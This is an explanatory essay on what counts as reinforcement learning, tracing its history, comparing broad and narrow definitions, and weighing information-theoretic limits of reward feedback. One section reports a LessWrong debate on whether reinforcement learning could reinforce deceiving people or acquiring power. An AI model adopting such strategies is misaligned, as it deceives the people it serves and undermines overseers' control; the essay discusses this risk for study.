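# What Counts as Reinforcement Learning, and Whether the Label Predicts How AI Systems Behave

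## Reinforcement learning and the other ways of training AI systems

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system in which an outside process scores the system's outputs and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more common. Engineers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go at championship level, to steer drones and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of language models. Researchers usually contrast it with supervised learning, in which the system trains on examples paired with correct answers. Most researchers can easily sort textbook cases into one category or the other, but they disagree about the cases in between and about whether a system's category predicts much about how it will behave.

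### The reward loop

In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, described a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each position in the game had its own matchbox, which held beads in a different colour for each possible move. On the machine's turn, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position, and its colour determined the move. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used as a reward, or removed beads from them as a punishment. Over many games good moves became more likely, although nobody had specified which moves were good.

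Michie's matchbox machine has every part of the loop. The situation is the position on the board, and the output is the move. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an output. Here it is the beads in the boxes, while in a modern system it is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that grades an output without identifying the best one. The update uses the reward to change the policy, and the loop begins again with the next situation.

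Rewards often arrive late. Michie's machine got one result per game, so when it won, any bad moves it had made earned extra beads along with the good ones. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky called working out which steps deserve the credit the "credit assignment problem" (Barto 2019, *Reinforcement Learning*). Much of the history below comes from Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the modern field.

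Outputs can also change the situation that comes next. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, writes this down in the notation of control engineering. At step t the world is in a state x(t), the policy chooses an action u(t), and the next state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t)),

where e(t) is a random disturbance. Each step earns a reward R(x(t), u(t)), and the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward over all the steps. If the designer knew the rule f, this would be a standard problem of optimal control. In reinforcement learning, as Recht presents it, the designer does not know f, and the system has to learn something about its surroundings from the results of its own actions.

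Methods deal with that ignorance differently. A model-based method learns or uses a model of the environment, which approximates f, and plans with it. A model-free method learns what to do in each situation directly from past rewards, without a model. Michie's machine was model-free because nothing in the boxes represented how an opponent might reply.

### Being told the answer and being told the score

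Supervised learning uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, which are called the ground truth. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which measures how far the system's output is from the ground truth. For a program that reads printed characters, the loss might be 0 when it identifies the right character and 1 when it does not. For a program that predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the square of the difference between the predicted and correct values. The procedure then searches for the version of the program with the smallest average loss. The aim is for that version to perform as well on new inputs of the same kind.

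In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich use the example of finding a good place to make a mobile phone call in an area with poor coverage. In the supervised version, the caller has been shown the best spot in each of several example neighbourhoods and has to learn from these where to stand in other neighbourhoods. In the reinforcement version, the caller walks around with only the phone's signal indicator as a guide. It rates the current spot but doesn't show where the best spot is or which way to walk next.

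Let R(x) be the signal strength at place x, and let b be the best place. The obvious measure of how badly the caller is doing is the regret, R(b) − R(x), but the caller cannot compute it without knowing b, which is what the caller is trying to find. Barto and Dietterich point to two other differences from supervised learning. The caller chooses where to take the next reading, whereas a supervised learner receives its inputs from a fixed source. The caller also needs only one good place, while a supervised learner has to do well on average over all the inputs it is likely to meet.

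The caller therefore has to explore, which means trying outputs whose value is uncertain. Exploration competes with exploitation, which means using outputs already known to score well, because testing a new street corner takes time away from talking at one that works. Barto and Dietterich argue that exploration is logically necessary in such a task. The caller can find the spot with the best reception only by comparing it with the others, which means visiting some that are worse. By contrast, a person looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can recognise the entry on sight and stop. Barto requires only that the outcome of a trial not be completely known beforehand, so exploration doesn't have to be random.

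Barto and Dietterich describe reinforcement learning as a combination of search and long-term memory, because search alone would not count as learning. The caller has learned something if they remember the good corner and walk straight to it next time.

The basic difference between the two versions of the task is the kind of feedback they provide. Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a draft chapter for a cognitive science textbook, calls the two kinds corrective and evaluative. If a child looks at a bird and says "dog", a parent may reply that it is a bird, which is corrective feedback because it contains the right answer. An exam grade is evaluative feedback. It shows how well the student did, but a student who saw only the grade could not work out how to answer any particular question.

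A correction also shows which way the output should change. If a program outputs 7 and the ground truth is 4, the output was 3 too high. A reward of 0.6 doesn't show which way to change the output, and it isn't even clear whether 0.6 is good until the system has tried something else. Barto compares the source of the reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing what would have improved it. The critic could even judge the film by its effect on other viewers, without having seen it. Similarly, a reward can be based entirely on an action's consequences, without any information about the action itself.

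Someone who knows the right answer can still use it to produce a score, by comparing the system's output with the answer and reporting only how well they match. Barto allows for this when he says that a reward does not have to depend on knowing the correct output. That leaves open what to call the training when the reward does depend on it.

Language models are also trained by self-supervised learning, which is supervised learning in which the correct output comes from the data itself. Their developers usually begin with a huge quantity of unlabelled text. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure corrects it towards the word that actually came next. Gureckis classifies next-word prediction as unsupervised learning because it has no explicit teacher. But each prediction has a known right answer, and that is the fact that matters in deciding what counts as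 reinforcement learning. A language model trained only in this way is a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further for a purpose such as answering questions, and some fine-tuning methods score the model's own text.

### Where the name came from

The word "reinforcement" comes from research on animals. Psychologists use it for an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat its last action in the same situation. Edward Thorndike stated the principle in 1911 as the Law of Effect: satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and discomfort weakens it.

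Alan Turing applied the idea to machines in a 1948 report. His "pleasure-pain system" would make a random choice whenever its next action was undetermined, and record that choice provisionally. A pain stimulus cancelled all the provisional entries, and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. Turing had no computer to test the design on and did little to develop it. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer, and Minsky described an analogue version in his Princeton doctoral dissertation.

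Farley and Clark's second paper, in 1955, was entirely about classifying patterns, which does not require reinforcement learning. Other researchers also shifted to pattern classification, and several kept using the vocabulary of reward and punishment.

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, shows how far the word could stretch. Rosenblatt (1962) defines a "reinforcement system" as any set of rules by which the strengths of a perceptron's connections may change over time. By that standard there is no such thing as a learning rule that is not reinforcement. Most of Rosenblatt's analysis uses one of three training procedures:

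- In response-controlled training, the perceptron's own response determines the direction of the change, whether or not the response was right.
- In stimulus-controlled training, a predetermined classification of the inputs determines the direction, and the perceptron's response has no influence.
- In error-corrective training, the connections change only after a wrong response, and the change depends on the difference between the required response and the one obtained.

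A modern reader would call stimulus-controlled and error-corrective training supervised learning, since both depend on someone knowing the right answer. Response-controlled training uses no outside judgement. None of the three involves learning from a score when the right answer is unknown.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff made a similar slip in 1960. They compared their learning algorithm to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", but the algorithm used error correction, adjusting the network to shrink the gap between actual and desired outputs. Barto finds the confusion understandable and blames the word "error", which in supervised learning means a distance from the right answer. Trial-and-error learning involves no such measurement, so in a later memoir, *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, he suggests calling it "trial-and-evaluation"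 instead. The early machines probably added to the confusion, because telling a network with only two possible responses that it was wrong also tells it the right answer. Widrow returned to the subject in 1973, when he and two colleagues studied "learning with a critic" in contrast to "learning with a teacher", but the work remained an isolated effort.

The revival began with a theory by A. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, that individual neurons are hedonists, each seeking a local equivalent of pleasure and avoiding a local equivalent of pain. In 1977 the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test the theory. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton soon followed as a graduate student. Parts of Klopf's theory did not hold up. But when Barto and Sutton read the older literature, they were surprised to find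 that trial-and-error learning had largely disappeared from machine learning, and that researchers who thought they were studying it had been studying supervised learning. They published their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, in 1998 and a much longer second edition in 2018. They won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the subject.

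### The question of 2024

The term "reinforcement learning" has come to cover more methods. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a guide to the current field, includes model-based methods, learning from fixed records of past behaviour, training on human feedback and the training of reasoning models. The training of reasoning models has made the subject commercially important. According to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, developers mainly trained models on increasing amounts of text from 2020 to 2023, and in 2024 they also began using reinforcement learning to train models to write out chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Amodei and attributes OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to this change, along with large gains in mathematics and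 software engineering.

On 5 May 2024, as that change was beginning, Chris Leong posted *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the informal debate about AI safety takes place (Leong, 2024). The post starts from an existing suggestion. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever methods the system tries and finds successful, and these might include deceiving people or acquiring power. If most of the danger comes from there, a developer who wants a system with a given level of ability should use as little reinforcement learning as possible to reach it, perhaps by training the system to imitate examples instead.

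The comparison has to hold ability fixed, because a weak system can do less damage than a strong one. Leong also raises the obvious objection that a system trained by imitation is still a black box, so its developers could not know that its inner workings were safe. Anyone who obtained such a system could also apply reinforcement learning to it afterwards. Leong still thought the question worth asking, in case regulation or agreement between developers one day made it possible to settle for less powerful systems.

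The discussion that followed soon turned to what "reinforcement learning" means. A broad definition includes any learning towards a numerical reward, while a narrower one includes only training in which outputs are scored and the right answer is unknown, so the system has to explore. If systems that fit the label behave less predictably, developers and regulators could treat heavy use of reinforcement learning as a warning sign and reduce its use as a safety measure. If the label is too broad to predict anything, the same policy would restrict harmless methods, allow dangerous ones under other names, and distract from whatever features of training do make a system hard to predict.

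## The broad definition, on which almost all learning qualifies

Sutton and Barto's textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do in each situation "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Taken alone, that description is broad, because nearly every training procedure in machine learning pushes some number up or down. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, go further and say that reinforcement learning "might be considered to encompass all of AI", on the grounds that an agent in an environment has to learn to behave successfully there.

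The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist went further in 2020, arguing that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a task as an optimisation problem so that a machine can work on it, and "not a technique". The blogger called it "(almost) the most general problem statement possible for any arbitrary task". On this view, anyone who tries to formalise what it means to do a task well, or even to be a creature that acts freely and wants things, will end up writing down a reinforcement learning problem.

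Sutton and Barto partly support the broad definition. They use the name for a problem, for the methods that solve it and for the field that studies both, and they count any method well suited to the problem. But straight after their definition they add that nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to discover the good ones by trying them. They also treat supervised learning as a separate kind of learning. The broad definition keeps their definition but drops the requirement that the learner discover good actions by trying them. Usage has been drifting toward the broad definition. Tedrake (2020) notes in *Robotic Manipulation*, MIT course notes still under revision in 2026, that the range of algorithms people might call reinforcement learning has broadened significantly.

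### Christiano's deliberate choice

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately adopted the broad usage in *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*. He wanted a name for the methods that work best when someone can provide concrete feedback, such as prediction accuracy or the score in a game. He thought this category was important for keeping AI systems under control. He had been calling it "supervised" learning, but decided that this was probably a mistake.

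His new criterion has almost only one requirement, which is that the objective comes in the form of numerical rewards that the algorithm actually receives. He admits that this is much broader than normal usage, and probably broader than what Sutton and Barto have in mind. He also drops several restrictions that people often attach to the term:

- The task need not involve a sequence of decisions.
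- The environment can be any process that computes rewards and observations, including a program that checks logical formulas or a human reviewer.
- Actions include "cognitive actions", such as allocating memory or forming an internal representation of the data. Christiano concedes that learning a representation doesn't feel like reinforcement learning, but formally a representation is just another output.

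Christiano includes supervised learning too, quoting Barto's remark that any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task, with small losses becoming large rewards. In the chapter containing that remark, Barto and Dietterich add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to do this, since it makes the problem harder. They also say there is no general way to convert in the other direction, because the two kinds of learning have different goals. Fitting supervised tasks into the reinforcement learning framework therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of task are alike.

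Christiano counts supervised learning as reinforcement learning but regards it as an important special case, because the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour. A program learning to label photographs gets the same photographs and labels whatever it guesses, so it has no need to explore and its developers can reuse the data. Narrower definitions of reinforcement learning exclude roughly these cases, so Christiano's disagreement with them is mostly about the name.

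### The argument and its easier premise

The case for the broad definition comes down to a short argument:

1. A reward can express any goal.
2. Any output of a system can count as an action.
3. Therefore any training towards a goal is reinforcement learning.

The premise about outputs is fairly easy to defend. *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* shows how to rewrite a general optimisation problem as a reinforcement learning problem with no changing situation at all. Suppose the task is to find the number x that makes f(x) = (x − 3)² as small as possible. Instead of adjusting x directly, a program can draw values of x at random from a bell curve centred on θ, and give each draw the reward R(x) = −f(x). The task is now to find the θ that maximises the expected reward,

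J(θ) = E[R(x)], where x is a random draw from the curve centred on θ.

The bell curve is the policy, and each number drawn from it is an action. A policy-gradient method makes sampled outputs more likely in proportion to the reward they earned, so here it moves the centre of the curve towards 3. Anyone who knows the formula for f can find the answer directly, but the method still counts as reinforcement learning under the broad definition, which doesn't require efficiency.

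### Whether a reward can express any goal

The other premise is a version of what Sutton called the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that having a goal always amounts to trying to maximize the expected total of a single number that the learner receives at each step.

Whether this is true depends on what a goal is. If the goal is a fixed pattern of behaviour, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out. Let π*(s) be the action that the designer wants in state s. The designer can then set the reward for taking action a to

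r(s, a) = +1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise.

A system that maximises this reward will do exactly what the designer wanted. However, the designer can write this reward only by knowing the right action in every state. The premise is therefore true in the cases that least resemble ordinary reinforcement learning.

The hypothesis is more interesting if a goal is a set of preferences among possible outcomes, including gambles between them. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly which preferences a reward can capture. Their main result concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. A Markov reward can reproduce a set of preferences if, and only if, the preferences satisfy five axioms:

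- **Completeness.** Given any two outcomes, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
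- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Roughly, putting the same step in front of two possible futures scales the difference between them by a discount factor, γ, and changes nothing else.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward is committed to all five, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every goal satisfies them. Their main example is completeness. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and neither may a walk on the beach and a breakfast, yet a reward function has to score them on a single scale. They also object that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals, and cite the Allais paradox, a common pattern in people's choices between gambles that violates the axiom.

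*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes an animal that needs to gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Suppose, for illustration, that foraging carries a 2% risk each day, staying in the burrow carries none, and the budget is an average of 1%. The best policy is to toss a coin each morning and forage on half the days. But if foraging earns a reward of a and staying in earns b, tossing the coin earns (a + b)/2 on average, which can't be more than the larger of a and b, so no choice of rewards makes it better than both always foraging and always staying in.

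Other goals can't be expressed by a reward that ignores what happened earlier. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses a 2021 result by Abel and other colleagues, who showed that such rewards, called Markov rewards, cannot express every preference among policies. Suppose a delivery robot passes through two towns, and its owner wants it to use the same side of the road in both but doesn't mind which. If the reward depends only on the current town and side, the combined reward for "left in both" and "right in both" equals the combined reward for the two inconsistent policies, because both sums contain the same four numbers. So the consistent policies can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

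The robot's owner can solve this problem by making the side used in the first town part of the state in the second. Defenders of the hypothesis can account for many goals this way, but a larger state does not help someone who does not rank justice against happiness. The hypothesis is still disputed. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues claimed in 2021 that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), written in response, argues against relying on a single number.

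The reward hypothesis looks false as a claim about every possible goal. This is a problem for nostalgebraist's version of the broad definition, which is meant to cover any task, and even wanting things in general, and therefore needs rewards that can express every kind of goal. Christiano's version avoids the problem because it applies only where someone has already supplied a numerical objective. Developers train practically every neural network on such an objective, so almost all of modern machine learning still counts as reinforcement learning under his definition.

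The critics would broaden the term further. Abel and colleagues want reinforcement learning to become the general science of intelligent agents, with reward maximisation as one special case.

### Evolution by natural selection

Natural selection is a hard case for any definition of reinforcement learning. It seems to fit the textbook wording, but people reading a paper on reinforcement learning don't expect it to be about evolution. Two participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether it counts.

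One participant started from Russell and Norvig's account of the task, which is to use observed rewards to learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy for an environment. Evolution qualifies if the reward is inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through its relatives) and the policy is a genome, which grows into a body and brain in the right environment. Evolution also has something like exploration and exploitation, because a mutation first appears in a few individuals and spreads through the species only if it helps. The participant granted that evolution works very differently from the algorithms engineers use, and that learning within an animal's lifetime is a much more central example.

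The other participant replied that a reward is always a proxy for something more complicated. Engineers design a reward to approximate what they really want, and evolution gave animals rewards that approximate fitness. Evolution itself has no proxy or separate reward function, because replicators tend to replicate much as entropy tends to increase. On this view, reinforcement learning is always an inner process that learns from a proxy for the standard set by an outer process. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar nesting, in which evolution or a market supplies the ground truth for the learning inside it.

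The first participant's counterexample was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself. Its reward depends only on whether it wins, which is all its programmers wanted, so the reward isn't a proxy for anything. Yet everyone agrees that AlphaZero is a central example of reinforcement learning, and it would still be one whatever its programmers' motives had been.

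The defender of the proxy requirement answered that a game is a trivial case, because the proxy is identical to the real objective, and that the interesting cases are open-ended ones, such as self-driving cars, where much of the difficulty lies in designing a good reward. That is a reasonable view about which problems matter, but the definition still fails. The requirement excludes AlphaZero unless a perfect match counts as a proxy, but then fitness could count as a proxy for itself, and the requirement would no longer exclude evolution.

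A better reason to hesitate about counting evolution as reinforcement learning is that Christiano requires the algorithm to actually receive its rewards, and Russell and Norvig speak of "observed" ones. In Michie's matchbox machine, the operator looked at the result of the game and then changed the beads, but nothing in nature measures an organism's fitness and then adjusts the gene pool. The number of descendants an organism leaves is both its score and the update to the gene pool.

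It also isn't obvious what the score would be. Imagine a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but which lowers the birth rate of the whole species as it becomes more common. The gene's share of the population will grow even if the species dwindles and the total number of copies falls. A programmer writing a reward function would have to choose which of these two quantities to reward. Hamidi and Deacon go further and deny that any single score could represent evolution. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and there is no fact about which is the better solution. Besides selecting for fitness, evolution keeps producing new ways of life, which a fitness score leaves out.

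Natural selection qualifies only if fitness counts as a signal that the process receives, which is a stretch. A genetic algorithm qualifies much more clearly, because a program calculates a score for each candidate and copies the best ones with random changes. Sutton and Barto accept that such methods can solve reinforcement learning problems, but leave them out of their book because they waste much of the available information by ignoring which states a candidate passed through and which actions it chose.

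### The charge that the term excludes nothing

Christiano's criterion excludes only a few methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one, without optimising any score. The usual complaint is that a term this broad is useless, because it barely distinguishes one trained system from another. One LessWrong commenter compared it to atomic theory, which is true of human beings but doesn't help them decide how to live. A developer who promised to use less reinforcement learning in this sense would have almost no other way to train a system.

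The breadth of the definition also makes it risky to claim that reinforcement learners in general are dangerous, or that they are safe. In *Three seasons of RL*, a post co-written for the newsletter Interconnects, Gilbert warns that when nobody is sure how to define the framework, developers can evade calls for transparency by saying that the problem formulation is vague.

Defenders can reply that a general framework can be useful without predicting anything. Christiano wanted to state an assumption about the systems he hoped to control, and a broad term suited that purpose. Gilbert distinguishes reinforcement learning as a framework from its use as a tool for optimising particular systems or as a metaphor for general intelligence. As a framework, it lets designers re-examine systems they had thought of as static. Predictive policing and credit scoring software, for instance, can feed back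 into the racial inequalities that shaped their data. Gilbert and colleagues have proposed "Reward Reports", documents that developers would update as a deployed system changes.

*How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) has a more everyday example. A company trains a model to stop its least committed subscribers from cancelling, and the model learns to put emojis in the subject lines of emails. Some of the most loyal customers find this annoying and leave. The company then retrains the model on data that the earlier model helped create. Each round of training might be ordinary supervised learning, so an engineer looking at one round at a time could miss the problem. An engineer used to thinking about reinforcement learning would be more likely to ask how the model's actions were changing its future data.

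This is a good defence of the framework, but it gives little support to the broad definition. The reinforcement learning perspective helps the subscription company because its model's outputs affect the next model's training data. Christiano describes supervised learning systems as those whose outputs don't have this effect, but his definition still counts them as reinforcement learning.

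## The explore-exploit criterion and its three conditions

The narrower definition comes from the discussion under Leong's question. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quoted nostalgebraist and Russell and Norvig on the breadth of the term and said that he saw it differently. He uses "reinforcement learning" for a "stereotypical core" of cases that meet three conditions:

- **Condition A:** some of the system's outputs are better than others.
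- **Condition B:** nobody has the ground truth, even afterwards, about what any particular output should have been.
- **Condition C:** the system therefore has to explore and exploit.

According to Byrnes, people generally face this situation when they want an AI system to win at board games, control a body on unpredictable terrain, write mathematical proofs, design chips or found companies. In all of these, someone can judge the outcome without knowing what the system should have done at each step.

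### What each condition requires

Condition A requires only some way of ranking outputs, and everything that Christiano's broad definition covers has one. So nearly everything the criterion excludes fails at least one of the other two conditions.

The words "even afterwards" in condition B exclude programs whose developers learn the right answer later. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature fails the condition because, by tomorrow evening, its developers will know the actual temperature and can correct the forecast by the exact number of degrees. A chess program that loses a game gets no such correction, because the result doesn't show which move it should have played instead.

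The word "nobody" is too strong if taken literally. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for a person to work out a best move in every position, so somebody could have told Michie's matchbox machine what to play. The machine is still a clear case of reinforcement learning, because its operator never consulted a list of best moves. Condition B makes more sense as a claim about the training procedure. Somebody may know the right output, as long as the procedure doesn't use it to correct the system.

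*The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into more than 10,000 categories, with a human rater who says only whether each guess is correct. Each photograph has a right label, but the program learns what it is only by guessing it. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a player who pulls one machine's lever learns what that machine pays and nothing about the others. A developer could therefore change whether a task meets condition B just by telling the program whether each guess is correct instead of giving it the right label.

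Condition C requires the same balance between exploring and exploiting that the phone caller has to strike. The criterion is weakest where Byrnes uses "therefore" to present this condition as a consequence of the first two.

### What a missing answer costs

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a learner loses when it gets a score instead of the answer. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a photograph has one of 1,000 labels, all equally likely as far as the learner can tell. Being told the label provides

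log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits.

Now suppose the learner guesses one label and hears only whether it was right. The chance of a correct guess is p = 0.001, and the average information in the reply is

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.0100 + 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

A correct guess gives as much information as being told the label, but a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. A wrong guess rules out one label and leaves 999. On average, being told the label gives about 870 times as much information as guessing.

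*Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) describes a simple way to learn from such replies. The learner guesses a label for every example, discards the wrong guesses and passes the rest to an ordinary supervised learning program. If the guesses are random and the supervised program needs 5,000 labelled examples, the learner will have to make about five million guesses.

Right-or-wrong feedback can provide less information than the correct answer, and the difference depends heavily on the number of possible answers. With two equally likely labels, both kinds of feedback provide exactly one bit, because "wrong" means the other label is correct. A spam filter that receives only "right" or "wrong" can therefore infer the correct label after every guess, so it fails condition B even though its feedback looks like a score.

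These figures are for a single guess, and the effect of right-or-wrong feedback over a whole course of training can be very different. In *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, Daniely and Halbertal (2013) studied learners that choose from a set of candidate rules for assigning labels. They proved that if one of the rules is perfectly accurate, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the learner's errors by at most roughly the number of labels. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) cites a result showing that, for any number of labels, there are sets of rules for which errors do increase by about that factor.

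Erez and colleagues dropped the assumption that one rule is perfect. They measured regret, here meaning how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule on its list would have made. With K labels, N candidate rules and T guesses, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is the smaller of

N + √T and √(KT).

A learner that sees the labels has a regret of about √T, which is about 1,000 extra mistakes over a million guesses with 1,000 possible labels. With right-or-wrong feedback and only 100 candidate rules, the figure is about 1,100, so the missing labels add only about 100 mistakes. With a million candidate rules, it rises to about 32,000. The result covers only finite lists of rules, and a neural network can represent far more than 100. Still, it shows that condition B alone doesn't determine how hard a task is.

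The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay applies the same arithmetic to language models. It estimates that identifying one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. A base model that has already learned a lot about language can predict much of the text, so each new token provides only about 3 bits. When a developer instead trains the model on a pass-or-fail task, each attempt provides at most one bit, and provides that much only if the model succeeds half the time. A 10,000-token attempt therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token.

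Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, explains why policy-gradient methods have this limit. Each update is the product of two things:

update = S × Adv.

S is the direction in which to adjust the network to make the sampled output more likely. The training procedure can compute it without any information about the reward. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better or worse than expected the output scored. All the information about the reward in the update comes from that number. If it can take only m different values, it carries at most log₂(m) bits, however large the network is.

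If training on mathematics problems provides so little information, a very small number of adjustable parameters should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by comparing two ways of training a model with 8 billion parameters: adjusting the whole model, or adjusting only an add-on of about 3 million parameters. Training used 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which provides about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The add-on did just as well. This result fits the calculation but doesn't establish it, since small changes to a capable model might be enough for other reasons. The article also says that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A model-based method, which learns to predict what it will observe, could get more information from each attempt.

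A few bits can still be very useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible with next-word prediction. It offers the speculative explanation that the reward measures success at the task itself, while most of the information in ordinary text has little to do with the task. But this works only if the base model can already nearly do the task. A model that had to learn language from pass-or-fail rewards would immediately be limited by how few bits they provide.

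### How Byrnes sorts the cases

Byrnes counts both model-free and model-based methods as central examples of reinforcement learning. He excludes several other methods and says which conditions they fail.

| Method | What it does | Conditions it fails, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs | Learns to give each photograph the label that people gave it | B and C |
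| Base language model | Learns to predict the next word of a text | B and C |
| Clustering | Sorts unlabelled items into groups of similar ones | A and C |
| A* and other exhaustive searches in simple, predictable settings | Finds, for example, the shortest route on a known map | C |
| Variational autoencoder | Compresses each item into a short, partly random code and learns to rebuild the item from it | C |

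The classifier and the base model are straightforward cases because the training procedure already has the label or the next word and can correct them towards it, whatever they output.

Clustering is more doubtful. Byrnes says it has no notion of better and worse outputs, but k-means, a common clustering method, scores a grouping by adding up the squared distances between the items and the centres of their groups, and a smaller total is better. Nobody knows the right grouping either, so k-means arguably meets both A and B. It fails condition C because the program has all the data and can calculate the score of any grouping without trying it out in the world.

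The same is true of A*. Some routes are shorter than others, and nobody has told the program which is shortest, but it can add up the distances on the map without anyone travelling the routes. Byrnes lists only condition C as failing, but one could object that A* also fails condition B, because it has proved that its route is the shortest by the time it finishes.

The variational autoencoder looks more like an explorer, because its training involves chance. Nobody knows the right code for a photograph, and the procedure draws each code partly at random. However, it can write the code as

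z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise and the network chooses μ and σ. Once the noise has been drawn, the procedure can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the rebuilt photograph, and compare that photograph with the original. It doesn't have to draw many codes and see which do best.

This rewriting, known as the reparameterization trick, also works for some reinforcement learning problems. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) treats the chance events in an environment as random numbers drawn in advance. Given those numbers, the policy alone determines what happens. Randomness in training therefore isn't a good test of whether a system explores.

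Byrnes's list also contradicts his "therefore", which implies that condition C follows from A and B. He lists A* and the variational autoencoder as meeting A and B but failing C. The argument needs another premise, that the value of an output can't be worked out without trying it. This premise holds for a person looking for the best phone reception in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, but not for a route-finding program with a complete map.

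### Who has to do the exploring

Even with the extra premise, it doesn't follow that the system in training has to explore. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, and makes no new trials. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest medicine as an application. Letting a half-trained system experiment on patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals have records of what doctors prescribed and how the patients fared. Some treatments led to better results than others, so condition A holds. The records don't show what the best treatment would have been for each patient, so condition B holds too, even though the system never explores.

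Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside the algorithm's scope. They assume that the record already includes enough examples of high-reward actions, because without them the program might be unable to discover such actions. In the medical case, the doctors did the exploring when they gave different treatments to similar patients. Barto and Dietterich's argument for exploration still holds, but somebody other than the learner can do the exploring.

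Offline reinforcement learning still differs from supervised learning on the doctors' decisions, which would train a program to prescribe what they prescribed. The offline learner is meant to do better than the doctors, so it has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. Its policy may then lead to situations that the record hardly covers.

That last problem can arise even when the training procedure has the right answers. Levine and colleagues give the example of a learner that is given the best action for every recorded situation and makes mistakes at a rate of ε in situations like those. Over a task of H steps, the best possible guarantee on its total mistakes grows in proportion to H²ε, because a single mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. If the learner can instead visit new situations under its own policy and be told the best action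 there, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the guarantees are 10 mistakes and 0.1, leaving out a constant.

The behaviour of the learner that visits new situations determines what data it gets, but this learner fails condition B because it receives the correct action each time. The offline learner meets condition B, even though its behaviour has no effect on its data. Whether a system influences its own data is therefore a separate question from whether the training procedure has the right answers.

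Christiano used the second question to identify supervised learning as a special case, while Wang and colleagues use it to separate supervised learning from reinforcement learning. This works for the on-policy methods they were studying, which learn from data that the current policy produces. If applied to all learning methods, it would exclude offline reinforcement learning and would count a learner that receives the correct action at every step as reinforcement learning.

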